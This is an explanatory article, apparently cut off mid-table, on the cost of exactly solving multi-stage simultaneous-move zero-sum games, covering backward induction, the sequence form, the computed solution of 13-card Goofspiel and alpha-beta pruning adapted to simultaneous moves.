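# Computing Nash equilibria of large multi-stage games: the cost of exact solutions and the solver designs that reduce it

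## Multi-stage games with simultaneous moves, and what it costs to solve them exactly

In a multi-stage game with simultaneous moves, the players choose at the same time, see what the others chose, and then choose again from the resulting situation. Rock, paper, scissors is such a game with a single stage. In the card game Goofspiel, two players bid for a series of prizes by each revealing a card at the same time, with one stage per prize. *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) lists auctions, autonomous driving and many video games as other examples.

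Solving a game of this kind means finding a strategy for each player that no opponent can exploit. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that one exists when two players have opposite interests, and for a single stage a computer finds it in a fraction of a second. Adding stages makes the problem harder because every pair of choices leads to a new situation. An exact solver must in principle work out good play in all of these situations, including those that sensible players would hardly ever reach.

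### Positions, strategies and equilibrium

A *position* is a state of the game at which the players choose. Both players know every past move, and only the opponent's current choice is hidden. The game that remains from a given position onward is a *subgame*. A single simultaneous choice is a *matrix game*, represented by a table with one row for each of the row player's moves and one column for each of the column player's moves. The entry A_ij is the row player's payoff when the players choose row i and column j. In a *zero-sum game*, the column player loses exactly that amount. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs doesn't change how either player should play, so a game in which the two players divide a fixed total also counts as zero-sum.

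Matching pennies is the standard small example. Both players show a coin, and the row player gets 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

A row player who always shows heads gets nothing once the opponent notices. Always showing heads is a *pure strategy*, one without randomness, and an opponent who knows which pure strategy a player is using in this game can beat it. A *mixed strategy* gives each move a probability. Showing heads with probability 1/2 earns the row player 1/2 on average, whatever the column player does.

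A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In matching pennies the equilibrium has both players mixing half and half. A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but all of them give the row player the same expected payoff, which is the *value* of the game, v. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the row player can guarantee at least v and the column player can hold the row player down to v. Writing x and y for the two mixed strategies and xAy for the expected payoff:

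max over x of (min over y of xAy) = min over y of (max over x of xAy) = v

Much of this no longer holds when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Different equilibria can then give the players different payoffs, and finding even one equilibrium is harder.

The *exploitability* of a strategy is the amount by which its payoff against a best-responding opponent falls below the value of the game. In matching pennies, a row player who shows heads with probability 0.6 gets 0.4 instead of 0.5 against an opponent who always shows tails, so the exploitability is 0.1. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. The usual notion of an approximate solution is the ε-equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

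### Solving a single matrix game

A linear program (LP) is a problem of making a linear quantity as large or as small as possible under linear constraints. The row player's problem in a matrix game with m rows has exactly that shape. The unknowns are the probabilities x_1, …, x_m and a number v:

- maximise v
- subject to x_1·A_1j + x_2·A_2j + … + x_m·A_mj ≥ v for every column j,
- x_1 + x_2 + … + x_m = 1, with no x_i below zero.

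The left side of each inequality is the row player's expected payoff if the column player picks column j. Each of these payoffs must be at least v, so the row player is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least v, and the program maximizes v. Checking each column is enough because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its columns, so no mixture is better for the column player than the best single column in it.

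For matching pennies, with x the probability of heads, the constraints are x ≥ v and 1 − x ≥ v. The largest v is 1/2, at x = 1/2. The column player's strategy comes from the *dual* linear program, which has the same optimal value. This equality is another way of stating the minimax theorem.

Solving a linear program takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues point out in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* that finding optimal strategies for a zero-sum matrix game is equivalent to solving linear programs, so there is no general shortcut. The lack of one hardly matters for tables with five or ten moves per player.

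### Backward induction

A game with several stages is a matrix game whose entries are themselves games. Kovařík and Lisý (2018), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, mention the apt name "stacked matrix games". If a solver already knew the value of the subgame behind every entry, it could write those values into the table and treat the current stage as an ordinary matrix game. *Backward induction* supplies the values by starting from the end:

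1. If the game is over, return the payoff.
2. Otherwise go through every pair of moves at the current position and find the value of the position it leads to, by applying this same procedure there. If chance intervenes, as when someone turns up a random card, average the values over the possible outcomes.
3. Write the values into a table, one entry per pair of moves.
4. Solve the table by linear programming, keep the mixed strategy for this position, and return the value to the position before.

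A two-stage game shows the procedure at work. The row player opens with Up or Down, the column player with Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | s | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four combinations end the game immediately. The fourth, Up and Left, leads to s, a round of matching pennies in which the row player's payoff is 1 or 0.

The solver first solves s, which has value 1/2, so the table becomes [[1/2, 0], [0, 1]]. Let p be the probability of Up. The row player earns p/2 on average against Left and 1 − p against Right. The smaller of these payoffs is largest when they are equal, so p = 2/3 and the whole game is worth 1/3. The same calculation for the column player gives Left a probability of 2/3. As a check, the players reach s with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, where the row player's average payoff is 1/2, and play Down and Right with probability 1/3 × 1/3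 = 1/9, for a payoff of 1. The other outcomes pay 0, so the expected payoff is 4/9 × 1/2 + 1/9 = 1/3.

We have to solve s before the first stage, because the right mix at the first stage depends on the value of s. A player who cannot work out that value has to guess it. Someone who looked only at the best possible result in s would write 1 in the top left corner, play Up and Down equally often, and guarantee 1/4 instead of 1/3.

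Backward induction finds a Nash equilibrium that is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that the strategies are in equilibrium at every position, including those that neither player should ever reach. In a zero-sum game, an ordinary equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game from the start, but it may be weak after an opponent's mistake because the guarantee does not depend on what happens there. Bošanský and colleagues note that a subgame-perfect strategy never lets the opponent recover what they lost through a bad move.

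### The number of positions

Suppose that each player has b moves at every position and that the game lasts d stages. Each position then has b² successors. There is one position at the first stage, b² at the second, b⁴ at the third, and the game has b^(2d) possible endings. The positions before the endings add up to

1 + b² + b⁴ + … + b^(2(d−1)) = (b^(2d) − 1) / (b² − 1),

and each of them calls for one linear program.

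If each player has five moves at each of ten stages, the game has 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, endings, and solving it requires about 4.0 × 10^12 small linear programs. A machine that solved a million of these per second would need 46 days. An eleventh stage would multiply the work by 25 and increase the time to more than three years, and a twelfth would increase it to almost eighty years.

The time needed to solve a position grows polynomially with b, while the number of positions grows exponentially with d. In long games, the number of positions determines whether a solver finishes. With five moves per player, each position requires solving a linear program with five rows and five columns, and each added stage multiplies the number of positions by about 25. Solving each linear program ten times faster would therefore not allow even one more stage in the same time. The last stage contains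 96 per cent of the positions and nearly all the work.

Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, in *Using Double-Oracle Method and Serialized Alpha-Beta Search for Pruning*, give the running time of full backward induction as on the order of LP × (mn)^(d−1), where m and n are the two players' numbers of moves and LP is the time to solve one m-by-n linear program. The bound is the same in the best case as in the worst, because plain backward induction visits every position. A game in which both players have an obviously best move at every stage therefore takes as long to solve as one of the same size that requires careful mixing throughout, which leaves room for improvement on the simpler games.

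Backward induction solves these games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree can be very large even when the rules fit on a page.

Memory is less of an obstacle if one only wants the game's value. A depth-first solver holds one partly filled table per stage, or 250 numbers in the ten-stage example. Storing what to play at every position, however, takes space proportional to the number of positions. The count above assumes that different histories never lead to the same position. Where they do, a solver can store the position's value and reuse it.

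### One large matrix, and the sequence form

In principle, one can solve the game without treating its stages separately. A pure strategy for the whole game specifies a move for every position that could arise. One can list both players' pure strategies in a single enormous table and solve it with one linear program.

Solving the game as a single table of complete plans takes far more computation than backward induction. If each player has two moves at each of three stages, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions. A plan specifies one of two moves at each position, so each player has 2^21 = 2,097,152 plans, and the table has more than four trillion entries for a game with 64 endings. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of positions, which itself grows exponentially with the number of stages.

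Some plans differ only at positions that their own earlier moves rule out. For example, a player who opens with Up doesn't need instructions for what to do after opening with Down. Merging such plans leaves 128 per player in the three-stage game, far fewer than before. But von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* shows that the reduced payoff table can still grow almost exponentially with the size of the tree. The table below gives the figures when each player has two moves at each stage. Its last column counts the unknown probabilities per player in the *sequence form*, which avoids this growth.

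| Stages | Positions | Endings | Complete plans per player | After merging | Sequences per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 32 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 21 | 64 | 2,097,152 | 128 | 43 |
| 4 | 85 | 256 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 32,768 | 171 |
| 5 | 341 | 1,024 | 4.5 × 10^102 | 2.1 × 10^9 | 683 |

One probability for each move at each position is enough to describe how a player behaves, so there is no need for a probability for every plan. But the chance of reaching an ending is then a product of several unknowns, such as the probability of Up times the probability of heads after Up, and a linear program cannot handle such products. The sequence form therefore replaces each product with a single unknown, called a weight, which is the probability with which a player makes a whole *sequence* of moves. The weights obey linear rules: the empty sequence has weight 1, and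 the weights of all the ways to continue a sequence at a given position add up to the weight of that sequence.

In the two-stage example the row player has the unknowns x_U and x_D for the opening moves, and x_UH and x_UT for Up followed by heads or tails. The program for the whole game is:

- maximise v
- subject to v ≤ w (the column player opens with Left) and v ≤ x_D (the column player opens with Right),
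- w ≤ x_UH and w ≤ x_UT (the column player then shows heads, or tails),
- x_U + x_D = 1 and x_UH + x_UT = x_U, with no x below zero.

Here w is the row player's expected payoff in s against the column player's best reply, multiplied by the probability that the row player went Up. The row player does best to split x_U evenly between x_UH and x_UT, which makes w equal to x_U/2, and to choose x_U so that x_U/2 equals x_D. That gives x_U = 2/3, x_UH = x_UT = 1/3 and v = 1/3, as before. Dividing each sequence's weight by the weight of the sequence it continues gives the probability of each move, so the row player plays heads after Up with probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

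A single linear program thus solves both stages at once, and its size grows linearly with the size of the game tree. Von Stengel credits this theorem to Romanovskii (1961) and to his own 1996 work. It holds for any two-player zero-sum game in which the players never forget what they knew or did, even if they cannot see the whole position.

The sequence form matters mainly because of that generality. A simultaneous choice can be modeled as two steps, in which the row player moves first and the column player then moves without seeing that choice. The positions that follow the row player's possible moves form an *information set*, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In the games described so far, this uncertainty lasts only until both moves are revealed at the end of the stage. In poker, the opponent's cards stay hidden from one betting round to the next, so the game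 does not split into subgames that a solver could solve one at a time, and plain backward induction cannot be applied.

For games where everything is revealed after each stage, the sequence form is usually a worse choice than backward induction. *Iterative Algorithms for Solving Finite Sequential Zero-Sum Games* (Bošanský, 2014) notes that the size of the program is linear in the size of the game tree, which grows exponentially with the number of moves. The game with five moves and ten stages would need a single program with about 2 × 10^13 unknowns per player, all held in memory at once, whereas backward induction uses small tables that it can discard.

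### What no exact method can avoid

Fortnow and colleagues study zero-sum matrix games that are too large to write out, but in which a short computer circuit produces any entry on request. Finding the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete, which means that every problem a computer can solve in exponential time reduces to it. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so no algorithm can be fast on all such games, even if it works from the rules alone and skips the enumeration.

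Approximating the value to within a fixed distance is easier than computing it exactly. A randomised algorithm can approximate it this closely in polynomial time if it can call a subroutine for problems in NP (those whose solutions are quick to check), though the task is still at least as hard as anything in NP. The difference arises because an exactly optimal mixture may need exponential space to write down, while a near-optimal one can be short. Lipton and Young (2002), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that each player has a near-optimal strategy that picks at random from a list of pure strategies whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number available to the opponent. For a table with 2^21 rows and columns and payoffs of 0 or 1, a list of 728 is enough to come within 0.1 of the value.

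These theorems concern a single choice among a vast number of moves, and they describe the hardest games in the class. They do not rule out that a particular game with many small stages, such as Goofspiel, has structure that a solver can use.

### How errors add up over the stages

If an exact solution takes too much computation, a solver can approximate the solution to each stage. The errors then propagate up the tree, so the accuracy of the overall solution depends on how fast they grow.

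Raising every entry of a matrix game by δ raises its value by exactly δ. Raising only some entries, or raising them by less, raises the value by an amount from 0 to δ, and the same holds for lowering them. So if each entry is wrong by at most δ, the value computed by the linear program is also wrong by at most δ.

Suppose the solver adds an error of at most ε each time it solves a table. At the last stage the entries are true payoffs, so the values it returns are off by at most ε. One stage earlier, the entries are already off by up to ε and the solver adds up to another ε, so the error is at most 2ε. At the root of a game with d stages, the error is at most dε. With ten stages and an error of at most 0.001 per stage, the computed value of the game is within 0.01 of the true value.

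This is a worst case, and in practice errors deep in the tree often have a smaller effect on the game's computed value. Suppose that in the two-stage example the solver puts the value of s at 0.55 instead of 0.5 and makes no other mistake. It then plays Up with probability 0.645 and computes a value of 0.355 for the game, which is 0.022 too high. This is less than half the original error of 0.05, because the players reach s less than half the time.

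The reported value is also higher than the payoff the strategy guarantees, which is only 0.323 when Up is played with probability 0.645. An accurate value therefore does not ensure a safe strategy, and the two need separate bounds. To avoid this, a solver can always pass back to the previous stage the payoff that its chosen strategy guarantees, so that the reported value is never too high for the player using that strategy. The argument above then applies to the strategy as well, and its exploitability is at most dε.

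Methods that learn from simulated play cannot do this, since they rely on average results, which may err in either direction. Kovařík and Lisý analyse a search in which a separate learning rule picks each player's moves at every position. Here ε is the most average *regret* a rule may have in the long run, where regret is how much better the best single move would have done than the moves the rule played. The estimated values are again off by about dε at most. But at a position with k stages to go, a strategy adapted to slightly wrong values can lose up to about 2kε at that stage alone. Adding these losses over all the stages bounds the exploitability of each player's strategy at d(d + 1)ε, which for ten stages is 110ε, eleven times the bound on the error in the value. In their experiments the strategies usually ended up much closer to equilibrium than that.

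## Thirteen-card Goofspiel: solving each position once and storing its value

In Goofspiel, different histories often lead to the same position, which the earlier count of positions assumed never happens. The 13-card game can play out in about 2.4 × 10^29 ways, but Rhoads and Bartholdi (2012), in *Computer Solution to the Game of Pure Strategy*, computed an equilibrium for the whole game by solving each distinct position once and storing its value. As far as they knew, nobody had previously analysed the game with more than five cards.

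### The rules, and why every fixed plan loses

Goofspiel uses three suits of an ordinary deck. The ace is worth 1 and the jack, queen and king are worth 11, 12 and 13. Each player holds one suit, and the third suit, the prizes, is shuffled and placed face down. In each of 13 rounds, the players turn up the next prize, choose one card each, and reveal their choices at the same time. The higher card wins the value of the prize. If the cards are equal, the players split the prize or, in some versions, discard it. All three cards then leave the game. The prizes add up to 91 points, so 46 points are enough to win.

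Each card a player bids is one they can't use to win a later prize. Suppose the first prize is the king, and one player bids the ace while the opponent bids the king. The player loses 13 points but now holds 2 to 13 against the opponent's 1 to 12, which should more than make up for the loss. If the opponent had bid a 2 instead, the player would have lost the same 13 points and gained almost no advantage in the remaining cards.

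A player who follows a deterministic strategy loses badly to an opponent who knows it. The opponent answers a king with the ace and any other card with the card one higher. This uses each of the opponent's cards exactly once, so the reply is always available, and it wins 12 of the 13 rounds. Even if the prize in the lost round is the king, the opponent wins by 78 points to 13.

A natural fixed plan is to match each prize with the card of the same rank. Ross (1970) proved in *Goofspiel* that matching is the best strategy against an opponent who plays cards at random, and that it wins by 28 points on average. Each card faces a random card whenever you play it, so only the prize it competes for matters, and the total is largest when high cards go with high prizes. But an opponent who recognises the pattern beats matching by 65 points.

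Ross also solved a variant in which the players bid before they see the prize. Random play is optimal for both players in this variant, because every order of play earns the same on average against a random opponent, so no computation is necessary. This argument fails when the prize is visible, and a solver has to compute the optimal mixture of bids at each position.

### Ross's recursion

Ross's report, which appeared as a journal article in 1971, also contains the recursion that Rhoads and Bartholdi later used in a slightly simpler form. They score the game by the difference in points: the winner of a round takes the value of the prize from the loser, and a tie pays nothing. Let V be the set of cards in player one's hand, Y the set in player two's hand and P the set of prizes still in the deck. Write f(V, Y, P) for the value of the remaining game to player one before the next prize appears,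 and f_k(V, Y, P) for its value once prize P_k is face up. Then

f(V, Y, P) = the average of f_k(V, Y, P) over all the prizes P_k in P,

f_k(V, Y, P) = the value of the matrix game with entries X_ij,

X_ij = P_k · sign(V_i − Y_j) + f(V∖V_i, Y∖Y_j, P∖P_k).

The entry X_ij is player one's expected payoff from playing card V_i against card Y_j. The first term is the payoff from the current round. Its sign is 1 if player one's card is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the cards are equal, so player one wins the prize, loses it or gets nothing. The second term is the value of the game that remains without the two played cards and the prize card (∖ means "without"). The recursion starts from f = 0 when no cards are left.

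This is backward induction with a chance move at every stage, when the prize is turned up. Ross kept a separate value for each prize that could be face up. Rhoads and Bartholdi average over the prizes first, so each combination of V, Y and P needs only one stored number instead of one for each prize in the deck.

A position with two cards each, which Rhoads and Bartholdi use as an example, is small enough to solve by hand. The queen and king remain as prizes, player one holds 2 and 4, and player two holds the ace and 3. The king is face up. After this round each player has one card left, and the higher one takes the queen:

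| | Ace | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 13 + 12 = 25 | −13 + 12 = −1 |
| **4** | 13 − 12 = 1 | 13 + 12 = 25 |

For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) in which both players must mix, the value is (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d). Here it is 626/50 = 12.52, and player one plays the 4 with probability 0.52. If the queen comes up first, the probabilities swap but the value is the same, so f({2, 4}, {1, 3}, {12, 13}) = 12.52.

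The players can reach this position in (11!)³, or about 6 × 10^22, ways, because the 11 cards that each player has used and the 11 prizes that are gone could each have appeared in any order. That history doesn't affect the rest of the game, since the points already won add the same constant to every entry of every later table and leave the right strategies unchanged. A solver can therefore compute this position's value, 12.52, once, store it, and look it up for any of the 1,331 positions with three cards each that can lead here.

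### Counting the work

With N cards, the prizes can appear in N! orders and each player can play their hand in N! orders, so the game can play out in (N!)³ ways, or about 2.4 × 10^29 for N = 13. A recursive program that stored no values would do work on this scale, because solving a position with N cards each requires solving N³ positions with N − 1 cards, and each of those requires solving (N − 1)³ more.

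With storage, only the distinct combinations count. There are C(13, j) ways to choose which j cards remain in a hand of 13, and the same number for the other hand and for the deck, which makes C(13, j)³ combinations. For each one the solver must solve j matrix games, one for each prize that could come up next. The total is

Σ j · C(13, j)³ ≈ 9.8 × 10^10 matrix games, with j running from 1 to 13.

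Swapping the two hands reverses the sign of the value, f(V, Y, P) = −f(Y, V, P), so the solver can skip one game in each pair, which leaves about 4.9 × 10^10 games. A machine that solved a million of them per second would finish in 14 hours. Playing through all 2.4 × 10^29 ways to play at the same speed would take about 8 × 10^15 years.

The next table gives the same counts for games of other sizes. The last column gives the peak number of values a solver must hold in memory if it keeps two adjacent hand sizes at a time and does not exploit symmetry.

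| Cards | Ways to play | Matrix games with storage | Values held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13,824 | 692 | 280 |
| 5 | 1,728,000 | 5,630 | 2,000 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 367,360 | 85,750 |
| 9 | 4.8 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^7 | 4.0 × 10^6 |
| 13 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 9.8 × 10^10 | 1.0 × 10^10 |
| 16 | 9.2 × 10^39 | 5.1 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^12 |

Solvers that work on the sequence form don't get this saving, because the sequence form assigns an unknown to each series of moves, and two histories that lead to the same cards still need separate unknowns. *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2023), a comparison of general-purpose solvers, lists four-card Goofspiel with 13,824 endings, as in the table, and 21,329 sequences per player. Ross's recursion solves the same game with 692 tables, the largest of which is four by four. Ross compared the recursion with listing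 complete plans for four cards, of which there are more than 8.4 billion per player.

The saving is easier to follow when the players know the order of the prizes in advance. The number of rounds played then determines which prizes are left, so a position consists of just the two hands. With seven cards, the tree contains 1 node at the first round, 49 at the second, 1,764 at the third, and 25,401,600 at the seventh, for a total of about 3.25 × 10^7 over all seven rounds. At the seventh round, however, each player has a single card, so only 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of hands are possible, and each appears in the tree 518,400 times. The whole game has C(14, 7) = 3,432 distinct pairs of hands, including the pair of empty hands at the end. With 13 cards and a known order, there are only C(26, 13) = 10,400,600 pairs. With or without storage, a solver can also reduce the work by pruning moves that cannot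 affect the solution.

### Bottom-up order and memory

Rhoads and Bartholdi compute the values from the smallest hands upward. The steps are:

1. Set the value of the empty game to 0.
2. For every combination of two hands and a deck with one card each, compute f from the recursion and store it.
3. Do the same for two cards each, reading the one-card values from the table, then for three cards each, and so on up to 13.
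4. After finishing one hand size, discard the size below it, because the next step reads only the values just computed.

Their program represents each set of cards as a string of bits, one bit per card. It numbers the combinations in a fixed order, so it can calculate a value's position in the table from the cards and doesn't have to store labels. It solves the matrix games with GLPK, a free linear programming package.

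The fourth step limits how much memory the solver needs. Hands of six and seven cards need the most, with 1,716³, or about 5.05 × 10^9, combinations for each size. At eight bytes per value, the two sizes together take 81 GB, or about 40 GB if the solver uses symmetry. The computer that Rhoads and Bartholdi used, at the computing centre in Hannover, had 160 nodes and 640 GB of memory.

They also estimate that a machine with 1 TB could solve the game up to 16 cards, which looks too optimistic. With 16 cards, the eight-card stage alone has 2.1 × 10^12 combinations, so even after halving by symmetry, 1 TB leaves about one byte per value, too little for useful precision. At eight bytes per value, 1 TB is easily enough for 14 cards but not for 15.

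Playing the solution takes more storage than finding it, since a player needs to know what to do in every position. Storing all the probabilities for 13 cards would take about 5 TB. Storing the values for all hand sizes instead takes only about 60 GB when symmetry is used, and a player can then recover the probabilities for the current position by solving one linear program of at most 13 rows and columns. For nine cards, the full list of probabilities takes less than 1 GB, and Rhoads wrote a program that played the nine-card game from such a list. It won most of its games, though the article doesn't report how many it played or against whom.

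### What the solution recommends

The value of the whole game was never in doubt. Both players start with the same cards, so by symmetry it is zero. What the computation adds is how to play, and the recommendations are odd. These are the probabilities of the first bid for some of the prizes that can come up first:

| First prize | Bids and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (41.4%), 3 (9.0%), 4 (49.6%) |
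| 2 | 2 (22.7%), 3 (2.2%), 4 (29.9%), 5 (9.8%), 6 (35.5%) |
| 7 | 1 (2.0%), 3 (6.9%), 5 (12.4%), 7 (16.8%), 8 (2.1%), 9 (20.2%), 11 (39.7%) |
| 12 | 2 (3.0%), 4 (5.6%), 6 (8.2%), 7 (0.8%), 8 (9.9%), 9 (2.8%), 10 (12.4%), 11 (6.5%), 13 (50.8%) |
| 13 | 1 (1.0%), 3 (3.7%), 5 (6.5%), 7 (8.7%), 9 (12.6%), 10 (1.3%), 13 (66.1%) |

For a prize of one point, the computed strategy never bids the ace and bids a 4 about half the time. Low cards win little later in the game, so perhaps losing a 4 is hardly worse than losing a 2. The strategy also alternates between odd and even cards, which is harder to explain. When the prize is the king, almost 99 per cent of the probability is on odd bids, but when it is the queen, the bids below the king are mostly even. Rhoads and Bartholdi call the pattern mysterious and offer no explanation. They also found that in every game from 5 to 13 cards, the strategy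 never bids the second or third highest card when the highest prize comes up first.

"Never" applies only to the one equilibrium that their program returned. The game may have others, and another equally good strategy might use some of the bids that this one leaves out. The documentation for the Gambit Project's *gambit-lp*, a current program for computing equilibria, has the same warning that the program identifies only one extreme point of the set of equilibria.

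### Fractions with a million digits

Goofspiel is hard to solve exactly because of the length of the numbers as well as the number of positions. All the payoffs are whole numbers, so every value and probability is a fraction that a computer can in principle store exactly. But solving a table involves multiplying its entries together, in products of two for a two-by-two table and of more for larger tables. The entries are themselves fractions from different subgames, usually with different denominators, so the number of digits multiplies at every stage.

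In the five-card game, when the ace is the first prize, the probability of bidding the ace is about 0.0470. The exact value is a fraction whose numerator and denominator each have more than 250 digits. Rhoads and Bartholdi computed exact solutions for up to seven cards, where the numerators and denominators reach about a million digits, around 4,000 times as many as with five cards. If the digit count kept growing at that rate, a single probability in the 13-card game would have about 6 × 10^16 digits and take up some 25 petabytes.

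The 13-card solution therefore uses floating point, which rounds each number to a fixed number of significant digits, usually about 16. The Gambit Project's solver uses exact fractions by default but also offers floating point. According to its documentation, exact fractions are slow in general, and floating point is acceptable for most games.

Rounding makes the result an approximation, but probably a very close one. Rhoads and Bartholdi publish no error bound, but the earlier bound of d(d + 1)ε on exploitability suggests how large the error could be. With 13 rounds and an error of a millionth of a point per table, the bound is less than 0.0002 of a point, in a game where the smallest prize is worth 1.

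In the abstract of their preprint, *The Game of Pure Strategy is solved!* (2012), Rhoads and Bartholdi wrote "solve", which they changed in the journal article to the more accurate "numerically solve". They computed a strategy for every position of the full game, with exploitability that should be too small to notice, but had no formula or short rule that a person could learn. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel* (2014), Lanctot, Lisý and Winands thank Bartholdi for sharing the solver's code. They study players that sample the game under a time limit instead of solving it.

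### Playing for the win instead of for points

Rhoads and Bartholdi solved the version of Goofspiel in which each player maximises the expected difference in points. People usually play to win by any margin, which calls for different strategies and makes each position larger because it must also include the current score.

In the two-card example, suppose the scores are level when the king comes up. Player one can win for certain by playing the 4, which gains at least one point over the last two rounds. The strategy that maximises points instead plays the 2 with probability 0.48. If player two also follows the equilibrium for points, player one then loses the game by a single point 23 per cent of the time. If player one is ten points behind, gaining one point is not enough. Player one must win both prizes, which requires playing the 2 against the ace or the 4 against the 3. This is matching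 pennies, so player one should play each card with probability 1/2. The probability of playing the 4 is therefore 0.52 when maximising points, 1 when trying to win from level scores, and 0.5 when trying to win from ten points behind.

Rhoads and Bartholdi point to a similar weakness in their nine-card strategy. When the 9 is the first prize, the strategy bids its own 9 about 75 per cent of the time. An opponent who always bids the ace on this prize gives up nine points in those games but keeps a stronger hand, which they judge to be worth more. In the remaining games the opponent loses the prize to a lower card and is much worse off. These losses balance the gains if the players are trying to maximize points, but a player who cares only about winning may accept a few heavy defeats in return for many small advantages. Rhoads and Bartholdi argue for this weakness but didn't measure how often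 bidding the ace wins.

Solving the game for a win, tie or loss requires adding the current score difference to V, Y and P. Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, tested how much the score difference matters in the five-card game. One player saw only some of four features (the current prize, the remaining prizes, the opponent's hand and the score difference), while the opponent saw the full history. Fujii used sampling to approximate an equilibrium for each of the 16 combinations of features. Averaged over the possible orders of revealing the features, the score difference raised the player's expected result by 0.101, about as much as the opponent's hand (0.096) and a third as much as the current prize (0.298). A player who saw all four features did slightly better than the opponent with the full history. Fujii attributes this to faster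 learning, since the history contains no other useful information.

The extra computation and memory needed for 13 cards are considerable but limited. Once one player leads by more than the remaining prizes are worth, the game is decided. The lead also cannot exceed the value of the prizes already played. Played and remaining prizes total 91, so the score difference in an undecided position is between −45 and 45, which gives at most 91 cases for each combination of cards. With symmetry, there would be up to 4.5 × 10^12 matrix games to solve, which would take up to 52 days at a million per second. Storing the values for two neighbouring hand sizes would take up to 3.7 TB at eight bytes per value. This is about six times the memory of the machine in Hannover, but large computing clusters now have much more.

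The version that maximises the chance of winning was unsolved in 2012, and nobody appears to have published a solution for 13 cards since. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) cites the 2012 result for the game as Ross defined it, with payoffs in points. Research on learning algorithms mostly needs small test games. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the version that maximises the chance of winning, with three to five cards. Even the five-card game has up to 347,810 information sets, because the test program treats different histories as distinct.

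## Goofspiel with a known card order: pruning dominated moves during the search

Storing values saves work when different histories lead to the same position, while pruning saves work by skipping positions whose values cannot affect the result. Pruning is the standard way to search deeper in chess and other turn-taking games. In *Alpha-Beta Pruning for Games with Simultaneous Moves*, Saffidine, Finnsson and Buro (2012) extended it to simultaneous moves and tested it on a version of Goofspiel in which the players know the order of the prizes, so chance plays no part.

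### Alpha-beta pruning in turn-taking games

When two players take turns, the value of a position is the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. Alpha-beta pruning carries two numbers down the tree. α is the payoff that the maximising player can already guarantee with a move examined earlier, and β is the payoff that the minimising player can already hold the maximising player to. Suppose the maximising player has one move worth 5, and the solver starts on a second. If it finds a reply that leaves the maximising player with 4, the second move is worth at most 4, so the solver can reject it without examining the other replies or computing its exact value.

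The saving depends on the order in which the solver tries the moves. In a tree with b moves per position and a depth of h moves, the solver examines all b^h endings in the worst case and roughly b^(h/2) in the best (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2025, *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*). With ten moves per position and a depth of six, that is a million endings in the worst case and on the order of a thousand in the best.

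### Why one good reply is not enough

This cut works because the minimising player sees the move before replying. When both players choose at once, one bad entry in a row doesn't rule the row out, because the column player can't be sure of reaching that entry without knowing which row was chosen. In matching pennies, the equilibrium strategy plays heads and tails half the time each, but both rows contain a 0, so a solver that rejected a row for one bad entry would reject both.

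The number of entries a solver must examine in a table depends on the equilibrium. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria*, consider tables with n rows and n columns. If one entry is strictly the lowest in its row and strictly the highest in its column, it is a pure equilibrium, and a solver can find it by examining a number of entries proportional to n. If the equilibrium mixes all the rows and columns, the solver may have to examine a number proportional to n², even if it chooses entries at random, so there is little to prune in such a position.

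### Testing for dominance with bounds

Between these extremes, a solver can often show that a move is dominated before examining every cell. Saffidine and colleagues call their method simultaneous-move alpha-beta, or SMAB. For the position that follows row i and column j, the solver keeps a pessimistic bound p_ij and an optimistic bound o_ij, both from the row player's point of view. These bounds start at the lowest and highest payoffs possible in the game. Once the solver knows the cell's exact value, it sets both bounds to that value.

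The solver can prune row a if it can find probabilities x_i for the other rows such that

- Σ x_i·p_ij ≥ o_aj for every column j, summing over all rows i other than a,
- Σ x_i = 1, with no x_i below zero.

The left side is the least that the mixture could earn against column j, and the right side is the most that row a could earn. If the inequality holds in every column, the mixture is at least as good as row a, whatever the unexamined cells contain. For a column b, the test looks for a mixture of the other columns whose optimistic value in every row is no higher than b's pessimistic value there.

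In a payoff table with rows (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), neither of the first two rows beats the third in both columns, but an even mixture of them earns 5 in each, so the solver can prune the third row. If the solver had not yet examined the third row's second cell, it would have to allow for a 10 there, the highest possible payoff. Only the second row, played alone, can match that, and it earns 0 in the first column, where the third row earns 4, so the solver would have to keep the third row for now.

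If the column player has only one move, the test reduces to the ordinary rule for turn-taking games, which discards a move if its optimistic value is no higher than the pessimistic value of some other move. Because the test allows ties, it can discard a move that some equilibria use, but the value of the game stays the same.

An example from Saffidine and colleagues shows a cut inside a subgame. The row player chooses between A1, which pays 5, and A2, which leads to the subgame H. The column player has no choice at this stage. The solver has examined only the first column of H:

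| H | B2 | B3 |
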